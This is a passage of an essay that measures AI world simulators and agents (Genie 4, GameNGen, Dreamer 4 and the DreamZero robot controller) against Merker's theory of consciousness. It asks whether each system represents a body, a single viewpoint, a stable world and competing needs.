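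Genie 4 does not settle the matter. Google DeepMind says on its product page that objects and details drift more noticeably in long simulations, after several complicated edits, or when the user moves around the scene. Drift during movement matters most here, because a stable world should not change just because the user moves. In *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, Popular AI (2026) gives the example of a player who walks round a castle and returns to find an extra tower. Popular AI asks whether the system maintains a reliable world or mainly predicts what the world should look like next.

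Predicting well and maintaining a world are not strict alternatives, since the first could involve the second. The tower also doesn't prove that the system has no world model, because a brain can misplace things in its simulation and still have one. Frequent mistakes after movement would show that the model is poor or short-lived, but showing that there is no model takes a different sort of evidence.

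Genie 4 also has a source of continuity that has little to do with space. Gangwar explains that a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, breaks a complicated prompt into steps, observes the scene as Genie generates it and revises the steps when the user intervenes. In the Chinese article's example, a stove catches fire, and smoke should follow, then the sprinklers, then people's reactions. A written list could keep these events in order without any record of where the stove is, so the list may partly explain why a Genie 4 scene stays coherent.

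### A body behind the hands

First-person pictures often suggest a body that the generator doesn't need to represent. One sample prompt for Genie 4 describes a dragon ride seen through the rider's eyes and specifies that the rider's head and torso never appear. The prompt includes the rider's hands on the reins, but the generator can draw the hands, the dragon's neck and the landscape without representing the rest of the rider. Another prompt describes a right hand holding a wand, with quiet breathing and creaking floorboards. The player will naturally imagine lungs and feet, but the generator only has to produce the sights and sounds that go together in such footage.

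Characters the player can see from outside are better evidence. Project Genie lets users specify a person, an animal or an object as the character and choose a first-person or third-person view. 凤凰网 describes a test of Genie 4 in which a mouse in a suit sits at a Victorian tea table. When the tester types that the mouse grows wings and flies, it takes off and lands on a coffee cup while porcupines walk past behind it. Users can also steer the mouse with the keyboard and switch between views.

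The system must somehow distinguish the thing the keys move from the table it moves across. Film from a skier's helmet camera contains no such distinction, so Genie comes closer to meeting Merker's second requirement than ordinary first-person video does. But the distinction could be shallow, because the model may have learned only that key presses change the part of the picture where the mouse is. A simulated body in Merker's sense has a posture and a position, and keeps them while out of sight.

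Some tests for this would be easy to run. A player could lower a hand with a ring on it, look elsewhere, and raise the hand again to see whether the ring is on the same finger. A large character should get stuck in a gap that a small one can pass through, even in a first-person view. Mirrors would be especially informative. In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, a Genie researcher cites a mirror's appearance as something the model has to infer without a game engine. If the hand in front of the mirror matched the reflected body, and the same body also cast the right shadow and got stuck in the right gaps, separately learned image patterns would be a less plausible explanation.

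Such a body would still have few movements. Parker-Holder and Fruchter list the limited range of actions as a weakness of Genie 3. Users can type in other events, but the character doesn't necessarily perform them. Genie 4 allows more kinds of change, but users enter an instruction for the mouse to grow wings in the same way as an instruction to add a porcupine. Merker's simulated body has a special place in the simulation because it is the only thing in it that the brain can move. Google's publications give less reason to think that Genie has a body of this kind than that it has any other part of the format.

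### The camera as an origin

The requirement Genie comes closest to meeting is a shared origin. A picture in correct perspective shows the direction of everything in it from a single point, which was the camera's position in the footage Genie learned from. In a first-person view, the character's hands and the street are both seen from the same point. The point itself never appears in the picture, which matches the blank Merker finds at the place we look out from.

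The model might represent the camera's position only implicitly, with no particular number or signal that encodes it. This wouldn't count against Genie on Merker's later account, which holds that the brain's viewpoint is implicit too. Genie could learn its viewpoint from how frames change with each command, much as the cortex could learn its own from shifts of gaze.

Merker, however, requires more than a viewpoint, which every photograph has. The system must locate both the body and the world from the origin, and the origin must lie inside the simulated head. In a third-person view, Genie's viewpoint is somewhere behind the character. One of the Genie 4 prompts describes a man playing the saxophone on a platform in a lake, with the camera attached to neither the man nor the platform. Genie produces this scene in the same way as the dragon ride. Users thus seem to choose the link between viewpoint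 and body for each world, whereas in Merker's account the task of turning the eyes and head fixes it permanently.

Sound is another way to examine the origin, since Merker thinks the brain puts sights and sounds in one spatial framework. If a character is talking on the left and the player turns to face them, the voice should move to the centre with the face. Genie 4 predicts sound and pictures jointly, so it could have learned this, but Google does not say whether its sounds come from particular directions. Google does say that the accuracy of real-time audio still needs work.

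A user could check the direction of the voice with headphones. Even a perfect result would not show whether the model uses one set of coordinates for sight and hearing or has learned separately how pictures and sounds change with each turn.

### Looking inside the model

Most of these questions concern what happens between the command and the picture, and better pictures alone will not answer them. Researchers can look for answers with a probe, a simple program that tries to read a particular fact from a model's internal activity. They have used probes to recover depth information from image generators, so it is reasonable to look for something similar in a world simulator.

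For the lamp post, researchers would generate many sessions in which they knew how far the player had turned. At each step, they would record the model's internal activity and the lamp post's direction from the player, including when it was out of view. They would then train the probe on some sessions and test it on others. Random guesses would be wrong by 90° on average. A probe with an average error of 5° would show that the activity contains accurate information about the unseen lamp post's direction.

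That would not show that the model has a map. Its internal activity includes a record of the earlier frames, and a powerful enough probe could work out the lamp post's direction from those frames by itself. Researchers therefore keep the probe simple and compare its results with those from a probe given only the compressed frames and the commands. If the simple probe does much better on the model's internal activity, the model has probably already calculated the direction.

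The most convincing step would be to alter the activity that seems to encode the player's direction, so that it corresponds to 60° instead of 30°, while leaving the earlier frames and the command unchanged. If the next frame showed the street as it should look from 60°, with the lamp post in the right place, the model would be using that information to draw the scene. If the frame stayed the same, the probe would have found information that the model contains but does not use in this way.

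To test for the full format, the same experiment would have to distinguish the body from the viewpoint. Turning the character's head should change the view without moving the feet or the lamp post, and moving a hand should leave the street unchanged. A model could pass every test of a scene's three-dimensional layout and still fail these, because a model of a street can be accurate without anybody in it.

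Google's descriptions of Genie 3 and Genie 4 include no tests of this kind, and outside researchers cannot easily do them without access to the model's internal activity. The arguments for and against a spatial world in Genie both rest on its behaviour. Genie 3 reliably produces the sort of pictures that Merker's format would produce, and it retains something about places out of view for up to a minute, but nobody can tell from this whether it represents a body in a world that stays still.

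### An invented world

Even if a future test found all four parts of the format in Genie, its simulation would still differ from Merker's in what it is about. Merker's simulation is supposed to reflect how things are. When an animal's simulation contains a pond ahead, there is normally one there, but the castle in a Genie session corresponds to no castle anywhere. The computers that run the model have a situation of their own, with a temperature, a power supply and a queue of requests, but Google describes no sensors that feed any of this into the scene.

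A scene based on a real place still does not track the generator's surroundings. heise online reports that Google has announced an extension of Genie that uses real locations from Street View. The resulting street may look much like an existing one, but it gives the generator no information about where the generator is. A user can also start a world from a picture, and could choose a photograph of the room that houses the computer. The first frame would then be accurate, but if somebody walked in a moment later, the generated room would stay empty because no new photograph had arrived.

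A serious reply is that the frames so far are the generator's circumstances. A brain has no direct access to a pond either, only signals from the senses and copies of its own commands. Genie has earlier frames and the player's commands, and each new frame has to fit both. It can get this wrong, as the castle with the extra tower shows. Someone wearing a virtual-reality headset is in a similar position. The castle they see is not there, but their reality space is still making a good estimate from the signals it receives, and nothing in Merker's theory implies that it has stopped working.

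The reply is right about places that the session has already shown. If the lamp post was at 20°, later frames can match or contradict that fact, and a system that keeps them consistent with it is doing something like keeping track of its surroundings. The comparison fails for anything new. A pedestrian approaching a corner may also think there is a 60 percent chance of a bakery and a 40 percent chance of a bank, but one of the two is already there, and the pedestrian can look round the corner to find out which. When Genie draws the bakery, there was no shop there beforehand that could make the drawing right or wrong. The person in the headset is in the pedestrian's position, because the computer running the virtual castle determines what is round the corner and the wearer's brain has to find out.

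The difference also affects mistakes about places already seen. An animal that misjudges the position of a tree can correct the mistake at its next glance, because it gets fresh light from the tree. When Genie adds a tower by mistake, the tower becomes part of the earlier frames, which are the only evidence the system has. Consistency with those frames then favors keeping the tower.

How much this counts against Genie depends on how we interpret Merker's condition. Accuracy cannot be necessary for every moment of experience, because people lying in bed can experience a castle in a dream. The condition makes more sense as a description of the simulation's normal function, which is to keep an animal informed about a world the animal did not make. A dreamer's brain resumes this function on waking, but Genie has never performed it.

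## Who chooses the actions in GameNGen

GameNGen is a neural network that imitates the 1993 shooting game Doom. A team at Google published it in August 2024, a year before Genie 3, and one of its developers, Shlomi Fruchter, later co-led the announcement of Genie 3. GameNGen's pictures are cruder than Genie 3's, but its paper explains the whole training procedure. Training began with an artificial player that chose its own actions, and the finished simulator runs without that player.

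### Two stages of training

Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (*Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, 2024) wanted a simulator that people could play, but they could not record enough people playing. So they first trained an agent with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that are rewarded. At each step the agent received a small picture of the screen, the game's map and its last 32 actions, and it chose its next action. It trained for 50 million steps.

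The rewards included these:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Killing an enemy | 1,000 |
| Hitting an enemy | 300 |
| Picking up an item or weapon | 100 |
| Gaining or losing one point of health | 10 gained or lost |
| Taking a hit | −100 |
| Dying | −5,000 |

The points put very different outcomes on a single scale. Suppose the agent can either fetch a medical kit that restores 25 health or kill an enemy with one shot. The kit is worth 100 + 250 = 350 points. The kill is worth 1,300, less one point for the bullet. If the enemy lands two hits first, each taking 15 health, the agent loses 500 points and the fight is still worth 799. But if the agent has only 20 health left, the second hit kills it, so it does better to fetch the kit. The best choice depends on the agent's condition, on what is around it and on what it can do in time, as in Merker's selection triangle.

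In the second stage, the researchers used the agent's recorded games to train the simulator. The recordings began with the agent's first random attempts. The simulator received the frames and actions but not the rewards. The researchers retrained Stable Diffusion, an image generator that normally works from a written description, on 70 million examples. They replaced the description with the agent's actions, so the network learned to predict the next frame from the previous 64 frames and the accompanying actions.

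The paper's notation keeps the two jobs apart. With o for frames and a for actions, the player and the simulator are

π(aₙ | earlier frames, earlier actions)

q(oₙ | earlier frames, actions so far, including aₙ)

The first formula, π, gives the probability of each possible next action. The second, q, also describes Genie and requires an action as input. When a person plays GameNGen, the person chooses the actions instead of π, and q stays the same.

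### Better pictures and the same division of labour

GameNGen produces 20 frames per second on a single TPU, a Google AI chip. The researchers showed ten people short clips of the simulation beside clips of the real game and asked which was real. The participants picked the real game 58 percent of the time with 1.6-second clips and 60 percent with 3.2-second clips, where guessing would give 50 percent. With clips taken after five to ten minutes of simulated play, they did no better than guessing. The researchers themselves could often tell them apart within seconds because they knew the simulator's weaknesses.

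*Matrix-Game 3.0* (2026) describes a newer simulator that runs at 40 frames per second in 720p, which is twice GameNGen's speed with 12 times as many pixels. GameNGen has access to little more than the last three seconds of play, whereas the simulator in *ReWorld* (2026) can regenerate its starting view after a 64-second trip out and back.

These improvements have not given the simulators any part in choosing actions. *ReWorld* reports the best "control" among the systems it compares, with the camera's rotation differing from the commanded rotation by about 12°. This error is part of how it measures control, so a simulator scores better by following commands more closely. In Parker-Holder and Fruchter's account of Genie 3, they gave goals to SIMA, an agent that Google DeepMind built for virtual worlds. SIMA sent movement commands to Genie 3, which simulated the results without any information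 about the goal.

### Choosing an action and carrying it out

A person can lose the use of their limbs and still choose, so GameNGen's lack of limbs doesn't show that it can't choose. A stroke in the brainstem can cause locked-in syndrome, in which someone is conscious but can move only their eyes. Such a person can be thirsty, notice a glass of water and look at it instead of the television. If their eyes stopped moving too, they could still want the water or turn their attention to a voice at the door.

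Merker's theory allows for this because the triangle operates before any muscle moves. Merker describes the conscious system as performing "a penultimate step in action control", which comes before the motor neurons act. Paralysis can therefore block the later steps while the triangle keeps working.

GameNGen responds well to a command to turn left, but it never issues one itself. If an engineer connected it to a robot that copied every turn on the screen, the robot would still turn only when somebody pressed a key. By contrast, if doctors could restore the paralysed person's movement, that person would reach for the water without being told.

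A simulator should be judged by whether some process in it relates possible targets and actions to a need, and whether the result influences what the system itself does next, so the lack of a moving body should not count against it.

### Drawing one frame from many

The simulator does settle on one of many possible pictures for each frame. GameNGen starts from random noise and removes it in four steps, and different noise can lead to a different picture. When the player opens a door, the room might be empty or contain a monster, depending on the noise. Each frame then influences later ones because it becomes part of their input.

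But the draw does not depend on any need. If the recordings make a monster 30 percent likely behind that door, a well-trained simulator will produce one about 30 percent of the time, and the simulator is no better or worse off either way. The draw also determines what is in the room, whereas Merker's triangle helps an animal decide what to do about it. In most frames, the draw has little to determine. Valevski and colleagues suspect that four steps are enough partly because the earlier frames strongly constrain the next one.

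One feature of GameNGen does bias the draw. The network makes one prediction with the earlier frames and another without them, and the system then increases the difference between them by half. This favours pictures that fit what came before, which one could call a preference for consistency. Its strength never changes, however, while an animal's thirst grows until the animal drinks and then fades. A preference of constant strength cannot indicate that one thing has become more urgent than another.

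### Opponents that fight back

Simulated characters look much more as if they choose their actions. Valevski and colleagues pasted monsters from one part of Doom into frames from another part where the training data never showed them. The monsters often fitted into the new scene, moved around, shot at the player and did damage.

A fighting game provides a better test, because an opponent has to respond to the player's moves. In *COMBAT*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator on about seven hours of Tekken 3, giving it Player 1's button presses but not Player 2's. In the simulated fights, Player 2 still blocks, counterattacks and strings blows together. To predict the footage well, the model had to learn how opponents tend to respond, which the paper describes as inferring Player 2's policy.

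This is good evidence that a simulator can contain something like a policy. If the network uses the distance between the fighters and an incoming kick to predict a block, it relates a threat to an action. It may also have learned that players fight differently when their health is low, in which case it also relates something like a need to their actions. What it has learned can still count as a policy even though it is part of a larger network.

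The training, however, rewarded the model only for matching the footage, not for helping Player 2. If the people in the recordings had kept walking into kicks, the most accurate model would have made Player 2 do the same. How often Player 2 attacked also varied a lot during training. At the first checkpoint that Agarwal and colleagues report, it attacked nearly four times as often as the human players. At the next it attacked 12 percent less often than them, and at the last about 1.8 times as often. When the researchers converted the model into a faster version, Player 2 became less responsive and attacked less. They leave training the model to win for future work.

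Even if Player 2 does choose its moves, the choice and the viewpoint are in different places, whereas Merker's theory puts the needs, the choice and the origin of the view in one simulated body. In Doom, the monster seems to choose, but the picture shows the scene from the player's eyes. In Tekken, the picture shows both fighters from the side. Player 2's choice affects only what Player 2 does, and the simulator keeps drawing both fighters regardless of who is winning. A simulator might also model a character's needs without having any of its own, just as a novelist who isn't hungry can work out what a starving character would steal.

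Genie 4's characters can speak to the user, which will make them seem even more like they choose their actions. But Google DeepMind still lists complex interactions between several independent agents as one of the model's limitations.

### Running without a player

A simulator doesn't need a live player. Valevski and colleagues tested GameNGen by feeding it actions from recorded games and comparing the result with the original footage. The two often diverged after a few steps, mainly because small differences in the speed of movement added up.

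Suppose the original player turned left to go through a doorway. In the simulation, the character may be slightly short of the doorway when the same command arrives, so it turns and walks into the wall. The recorded commands then continue as if it had gone through, because each was a response to what the player saw in the original game and not to the new scene.

Random commands have the same defect, because the frames have no effect on them. The commands do affect the frames, and somebody watching the screen might see a character that explores and fights with no human in control. But a player's next action depends on what is on the screen, as the formula for π requires, while a script or a random number generator would produce the same action whether the screen showed a monster, a medical kit or a blank wall.

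An engineer could train the network to predict the next action as well as the next frame, and then feed its predictions back in as input. The network would then have a policy copied from the recorded player. It would also be a different kind of system, because it would select actions as well as simulate their results.

### The recorded agent's habits

GameNGen may already contain part of a policy for choosing actions, because it learned from an agent that had one. Valevski and colleagues noticed that an enemy may appear if a player keeps shooting at nothing. They explain that the agent usually shot when enemies were present, so the simulator learned to associate shooting with enemies.

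Some made-up numbers show how this could happen. Suppose an enemy was in view 20 percent of the time, and the agent was shooting 60 percent of the time when it could see an enemy and 5 percent of the time when it could not. The probability that an enemy was in view, given that the agent was shooting, is then

(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 75 percent

Because the agent shot when it saw an enemy, the simulator makes an enemy more likely when it receives a shot as input. Its weights contain information about what the agent tended to choose, but it uses that information to predict the scene. Someone could work backwards from the simulator to estimate what the agent would have done in a given situation, but GameNGen doesn't calculate this during play.

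Another experiment shows that the simulator depends little on these habits. The researchers trained a second version on games in which a program chose actions at random. They tested both versions on recordings of people playing, measuring in decibels how closely the simulated frames matched the recorded ones. For the next frame, the version trained on the agent's games scored 25.06 and the version trained on random play scored 24.42. After three seconds of simulation, the scores were 19.02 and 16.84.

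The difference was largest in areas at a medium distance from the starting point, and the researchers attribute the limits of random play to how little of the game it explores. The agent's choices therefore helped mainly by reaching more of the game. A simulator can learn to produce a playable world from recordings of random actions.

### Prediction error as a need

Any of these processes would be closer to the kind of selection Merker describes if the simulator had a need. One possible need is to predict accurately. The training loss measures the simulator's prediction error, and training changes the network to reduce it. Training to reduce this loss shaped GameNGen much as survival and reproduction shaped animals.

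During play, however, there is no correct frame to compare with the simulated one, so the system computes no loss and its weights stay the same no matter how badly it performs. Even during training, a high loss could not make the network look for easier or more informative frames, because its examples came from a fixed collection. Evolution favoured animals that found water, but an animal goes to the pond today because of thirst, a present state of its body.

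A better argument starts from how GameNGen corrects errors while it runs. Small errors in one frame enter the input for the next, so they tend to grow. In one example, the player stood still and the picture became badly degraded after 20 to 30 steps. The researchers fixed this by adding random noise to the earlier frames during training, which taught the network to correct flawed input. With this change, the simulation stays stable for minutes. The network keeps its pictures within a normal range by counteracting departures from it, broadly as the body regulates its blood gases.

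On Merker's account, the body's routine adjustments, such as those to blood gases, stay unconscious until the animal may have to act on its surroundings. GameNGen's corrections are all routine in this sense. A deteriorating picture never competes with another need and never gives the system a reason to move the character one way instead of another.

### The health display

Doom shows the character's health as a number at the bottom of the screen, and within the game this number represents something very like a need. It falls when a monster hits the character and rises when the character uses a medical kit. GameNGen has to redraw the number in every frame, or it would be lost after about three seconds. The number also seems to influence the rest of the scene. Valevski and colleagues suggest that the network uses the health and ammunition displays to estimate whether the player has already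 killed the enemies in an area.

Someone could reasonably argue that this is enough, because Merker includes the animal's motivational state in the brain's global best estimate, and GameNGen's running estimate of its world includes a health level that affects what comes next.

But the health level affects only what GameNGen draws. When health falls to 10, a sensible player looks for a medical kit. GameNGen draws the corridor that leads to the kit or the one that leads to more monsters, depending on which way the player turns. Even the character's death changes nothing for the simulator. The researchers also trained a version on Chrome Dino, a browser game about a running dinosaur, and joined the end of one recorded game to the start of another. That version learned to restart by itself after the game ended, predicting the new game as it would any other change of scene.

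The agent from the first stage is a fairer comparison than an animal, because after training it could also play without rewards. The rewards had already shaped how it responded to the screen, so a low health number could lead it to avoid a fight. Researchers could test this by changing the number from 100 to 10 and checking whether the agent chose different actions. In GameNGen, the same edit could change only the picture, and it might not change even that, since the network tends to ignore small local changes to its input.

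There is therefore a stronger case that the agent had needs than that the simulator did, but a weaker case that it represented a world. The agent was a small network that chose its next action from two pictures and a list of recent actions, and nothing in the paper suggests that it represented a body moving through stable surroundings.

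## Dreamer 4 and robots that act on generated video

GameNGen's developers first trained an agent, then used its gameplay to build a simulator that chooses no actions. Google DeepMind worked in the opposite order for Dreamer 4, building a simulator of the video game Minecraft and then training an agent inside it (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). Robot builders have combined simulation with choice in another way, using controllers that generate video of what the robot is about to do and produce motor commands to match.

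### Practising in a simulated Minecraft

Minecraft players gather materials and craft them into tools, which let them dig up harder materials. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to get a diamond. Hafner and colleagues wanted an agent that could do this without practising in the real game, because a half-trained agent can be dangerous when it controls a robot, for example. They used 2,541 hours of recorded human play, including the players' actions and a log of events such as picking up an item.

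Training had three stages:

1. A network learned to predict the next frame, in compressed form, from the earlier frames and actions. This is the world model, and on its own it does the same job as Genie.
2. The researchers added an input that names one of 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting an iron pickaxe. The network learned to predict what human players did next on that task and when they earned a reward, which the event log showed they did by completing it. The action predictions became the agent's first policy, which copied people.
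3. The policy practised inside the world model. Starting from a moment in a recording, the policy chose an action, the world model generated the next frame, the network predicted the reward, and the cycle repeated.

The frames stay compressed during this practice. The researchers turned some of the imagined sequences into pictures only so that people could look at them.

The agent learns from rewards by comparing what happened with what it expected. Part of the network estimates a situation's value, the total reward the agent can expect from there, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay, a twentieth of a second, reduces a reward's weight by 0.3 percent. A reward of 1 is therefore worth about 0.55 if it is ten seconds away and less than 0.03 if it is a minute away.

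Suppose the task is to mine a log, the agent is facing a tree, and the estimated value is 0.5. In one imagined sequence, the agent keeps hitting the tree and gets the log after three seconds, which is worth 0.84. This is above the estimate, so training makes those actions more likely. In another, it wanders off and gets nothing, so training makes those actions less likely.

The practice is useful only if the simulated game is accurate. If logs sometimes turned into planks by themselves, the agent might learn to wait for that. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that errors also compound along the sequences the policy chooses. To check accuracy, a person attempted 16 tasks inside the simulator, such as building a wall and riding a boat, and completed 14. Only 5 could be completed in the larger version of Oasis, partly because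 it generated large structures after the player had placed a few blocks.

### Seven diamonds in a thousand games

Hafner and colleagues then had the agent play the real game 1,000 times, for an hour each time, in random worlds and with an empty inventory. They compared it with versions that had only learned to copy people:

| Item obtained | Copying people, trained from scratch | Copying people, starting from the world model | Dreamer 4, after imagined practice |
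|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 97.3% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ingot | 4.3% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

The successful games took 20.7 minutes on average to reach a diamond, about as long as an experienced person needs. Seven successes are too few to estimate precisely how often the agent would succeed, so the iron pickaxe is a better measure of what each stage added. Starting from the world model raised the success rate for the pickaxe from 0.6 to 16.9 percent, although that version had also learned from more of the recordings. Imagined practice then raised it to 29.0 percent. Learning to predict the game thus seems to have helped the agent choose actions even before it practised on imagined sequences.

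### What the agent uses when it plays

Dreamer 4 generates imagined sequences only during training. When it plays the real game, each new frame enters the network, and the policy chooses an action from the network's internal activity. The agent still uses the network that learned to predict the game, but to interpret the last 9.6 seconds of play, not to generate future frames.

Merker would consider this the more relevant use, because his simulation represents the present and he treats imagining alternatives as a separate ability. A chess program examines huge numbers of possible futures before each move, yet it has no body or surroundings to represent. Some agents also examine possible futures before acting, using a learned world model. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) contrasts training a policy on imagined sequences with planning a new sequence of actions at each decision.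 An agent that plans at each decision uses its simulator to choose in real time, but the imagined futures would not give it Merker's format. To have that format, it would need to plan from a model of its present situation as a body in a world.

One detail of Dreamer 4's design fits Merker's account well. The task input can influence the predicted world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise the network might learn to predict a tree merely because the task is to find wood. An animal's simulation needs the same separation, since thirst should make the animal look for water without making it see water that isn't there.

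Some evidence also suggests that Dreamer 4 separates the player's movements from the surroundings. Besides its ordinary landscape, Minecraft has two other "dimensions", one full of lava and red blocks and the other of yellow blocks and black towers. The researchers trained a version on video from all three, but supplied the players' actions only for the ordinary landscape. The network still learned to predict the effects of actions in the other two, and its accuracy there improved by about three quarters as much as it would have with actions supplied for all three. It had evidently learned something general about what the controls do. That is a step towards representing a body as distinct from its surroundings, although the network could learn how a key press changes the view without a model of arms and legs.

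Unlike Genie, the agent also has an outside world that can correct its mistakes, because each new frame comes from the real game. However, Dreamer 4 keeps only 9.6 seconds of frames, so if the agent turns away from a furnace for longer than that, it loses the frames that showed it. Nothing in the paper suggests that the network keeps a lasting map.

### A robot that predicts its camera views

A world action model predicts future video and uses the prediction to help generate a robot's movements. The design spread quickly in 2026. 1X uses one to control its humanoid robot NEO, and anyone can download Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) and Runway's *Praxis-1*. In *Cosmos Policy* (2026), the same video model can act directly or plan by predicting the results of its actions.

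NVIDIA's DreamZero is among the best documented. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, started with a video generator of 14 billion parameters and trained it on about 500 hours of recordings in which people remotely controlled a mobile two-armed robot in homes, shops and offices. The network learned to predict the robot's camera views and its movements together. In symbols, it models

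p(future frames, movements | past frames, instruction, joint positions)

which Ye and colleagues break down into two factors:

p(future frames | past frames, instruction, joint positions) × p(movements | past and future frames, joint positions)

The instruction appears only in the first factor. Suppose a cup and a fork are on a table and the instruction is to put the cup on a coaster. The first factor favours video in which the gripper goes to the cup, and the second gives the movements that would produce what the video shows. On this description, predicting the video determines what the robot should do, leaving only how to do it. GameNGen's generated frames do not determine what to do in this way.

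The robot repeats the following cycle until it finishes the task:

1. The network receives up to 6.6 seconds of recent camera frames, the current positions of the robot's joints and the instruction.
2. It starts with random noise in place of both the next 1.6 seconds of video and the 48 movement commands for that period, and refines them together.
3. The robot begins to carry out the commands while the network works on the next prediction.
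4. New camera frames and joint positions arrive and enter the network's memory. The system discards the video it predicted.

The last step prevents mistakes from building up. If the predicted video shows the gripper lifting the cup but the real gripper misses, the next camera frame shows the cup still on the table, and the network plans from that frame.

A simple version took 5.7 seconds per cycle, far too slow for a robot that has to react. The researchers cut this to 150 milliseconds, or about seven cycles a second, using two of NVIDIA's GB200 processors. That is within the few hundred milliseconds that the brain has between gaze shifts in Merker's theory.

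### What the robot can do

Ye and colleagues tested DreamZero in places and with objects that were not in its training data, and scored each attempt by how much of the task the robot completed. On ten kinds of task in the training data, such as stacking bowls and folding shirts, DreamZero averaged 62.2 percent. The best competing controller, which outputs movements without predicting video, averaged 27.4 percent. On ten kinds of task missing from the training data, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, DreamZero scored 39.5 percent and the competing controller scored 16.3 percent.

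These scores include partial successes. In a separate test, a single-armed robot attempted tasks that required actions missing from its training data. It averaged 49 percent progress but finished only 22.5 percent of its attempts. DreamZero can often start an unfamiliar task sensibly, but it is far from reliable.

Most failures came from the predicted video. The robot usually carried out what the video showed, even when it was wrong. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (Chen, 2026) reports that wrong predictions of motion also led to wrong actions in other world action models. These failures are good evidence that the video and the movements are closely linked, but weaker evidence that the video causes the movements, because one network generates both and a single error in how it represents the scene could spoil both.

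### Predicted futures and a record of the present

DreamZero generates video of one future and acts on it, without comparing several futures to pick the best. The video still represents something that has not happened yet, since it shows the gripper at the cup while the real gripper is on its way. A model of the kind Merker describes would show the gripper where it is now.

The difference is less sharp over very short periods. Signals take time to travel through a brain, so an accurate estimate of the present involves some prediction. But DreamZero's video runs 1.6 seconds ahead and depends on the instruction. Given a different instruction, DreamZero would generate a different video of the same table, even though the present positions of the cup and the fork would be the same.

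The robot may not need a clear picture of the future. DreamZero reaches its top speed by removing the noise in one step instead of four. The researchers trained this fast version to produce accurate movements while the video is still mostly noise. It completed 74 percent of a table-clearing task, compared with 83 percent for the slower version, a difference that could be due to chance.

The controller in *Fast-WAM* (2026) learns to predict video during training but generates none when it acts. Like Dreamer 4, it chooses actions from the network's representation of the present. Researchers disagree about how much this hurts performance. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (2026) reports that such controllers succeed nearly as often as those that generate video and respond much faster, but other work finds that predicting the future while acting helps robots cope better when conditions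 change.

*OpenWAM* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can generate video and movements in any order. If it generates the movements first, the video cannot have helped choose them, although it may look just as convincing. So we can't tell from a convincing video of a robot's next few seconds whether the robot used it to choose its movements.

The part of DreamZero closest to Merker's simulation is the record of recent camera frames and joint positions, together with whatever the network infers from them. This record is about a real body in a real place, and the robot updates it continually. It is much less certain that the record has the nested format.

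DreamZero's biggest improvement on Genie concerns the body. The robot measures its own joints, so it has information about its arms even when they are out of the cameras' view. DreamZero also adapted to a different two-armed robot after 30 minutes of recordings, and could still handle objects that were not in those recordings. This suggests that much of its knowledge of the world doesn't depend on a particular body, although the two robots had similar grippers and gave the network similar images.

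The system shows less sign of a single viewpoint. When a robot has several cameras, the system puts their pictures side by side in one frame, each with its own perspective. The network might merge them internally, as human vision merges the views from two eyes, but it could also learn which movements go with which combination of pictures without working out a common origin.

The record is also too short to show that the robot represents a stable world. A cup that has been out of sight for ten seconds no longer appears in any frame the network can use. Ye and colleagues did not test tasks that depend on memory. But they have released the model's weights, so other researchers could check whether it encodes the direction of an unseen cup. Outsiders cannot easily do this with Genie.

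### Rewards and instructions as needs

In Merker's selection triangle, targets and actions constrain each other, and both depend on needs. There is a good case that targets and actions constrain each other in DreamZero, because it refines the predicted scene and the movements together. If the robot can use either arm, the position of each arm can affect which cup it reaches for. The task input in Dreamer 4 and the instruction in DreamZero also make one target matter more than another. GameNGen has nothing that does this when it runs.

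The best argument for counting these tasks as needs is that they do a similar job. Given the same trees and crafting table, Dreamer 4 chops wood when its task is to mine logs and makes planks when its task is to craft them. It doesn't seem to matter that people chose the tasks. Animals did not choose to need water either, and in Merker's account thirst reaches the midbrain's map of the world from another part of the brain. A waiter who fetches a glass because a customer asked for one still has to combine that goal with the positions of the glass and his own hand.

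The waiter may also be hungry, tired or worried about a hot plate, and any of these can interrupt the errand. Similarly, an animal that finds food while looking for water can change its plans. Dreamer 4, however, receives one task at a time. To get it to a diamond, the researchers gave it a fixed list of 25 steps, starting with ten logs and twenty planks. If it passes iron ore while the current step is to collect logs, nothing in its input indicates that iron will be useful later.

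The reward does not fill this gap. It shaped the policy during training, but the agent doesn't need it to play. Even in training, the method uses only whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, not by how much, so that every task gets equal attention. This is sensible for teaching 20 skills, but it leaves out the information that would let an urgent need outweigh a minor one. Minecraft characters can starve or die in fights, yet none of the 20 tasks is to eat or stay safe. The agent may do both because the people it copied did, or because dying would stop it from collecting logs, but it has no separate input that grows stronger as its character weakens.

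Cosmos Policy comes a little closer. According to *GlanceWAM* (2026), it generates a value estimate along with its movements and predicted frames, so something like expected reward is present while the robot acts. But the estimate is of how well the current task will go, so the robot could not use a high value for folding a shirt to decide whether it should be recharging instead.

An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner of the kind Gardner described to Merker does better in this respect:

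| Possible need | Present while the system acts | Depends on the system's own condition | Competes with other needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| An animal's thirst | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dreamer 4's reward | No, only in training | No | No |
| Dreamer 4's task input | Yes | No, it follows a fixed list | No |
| DreamZero's instruction | Yes | No | No |
| A vacuum cleaner's battery level | Yes | Yes | Yes, with cleaning |

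The vacuum cleaner has competing demands but doesn't need a detailed model of the world, while DreamZero has a much richer model and only one demand. Engineers could combine the two by giving DreamZero its battery level and motor temperatures as extra inputs. If clearing another plate were worth 3 units, and recharging were worth 1 with a half-full battery and 20 with a nearly empty one, the robot should at some point leave the plates and go to the charger. It should leave earlier if the charger is far away, but might clear one more plate if that plate is on the way.

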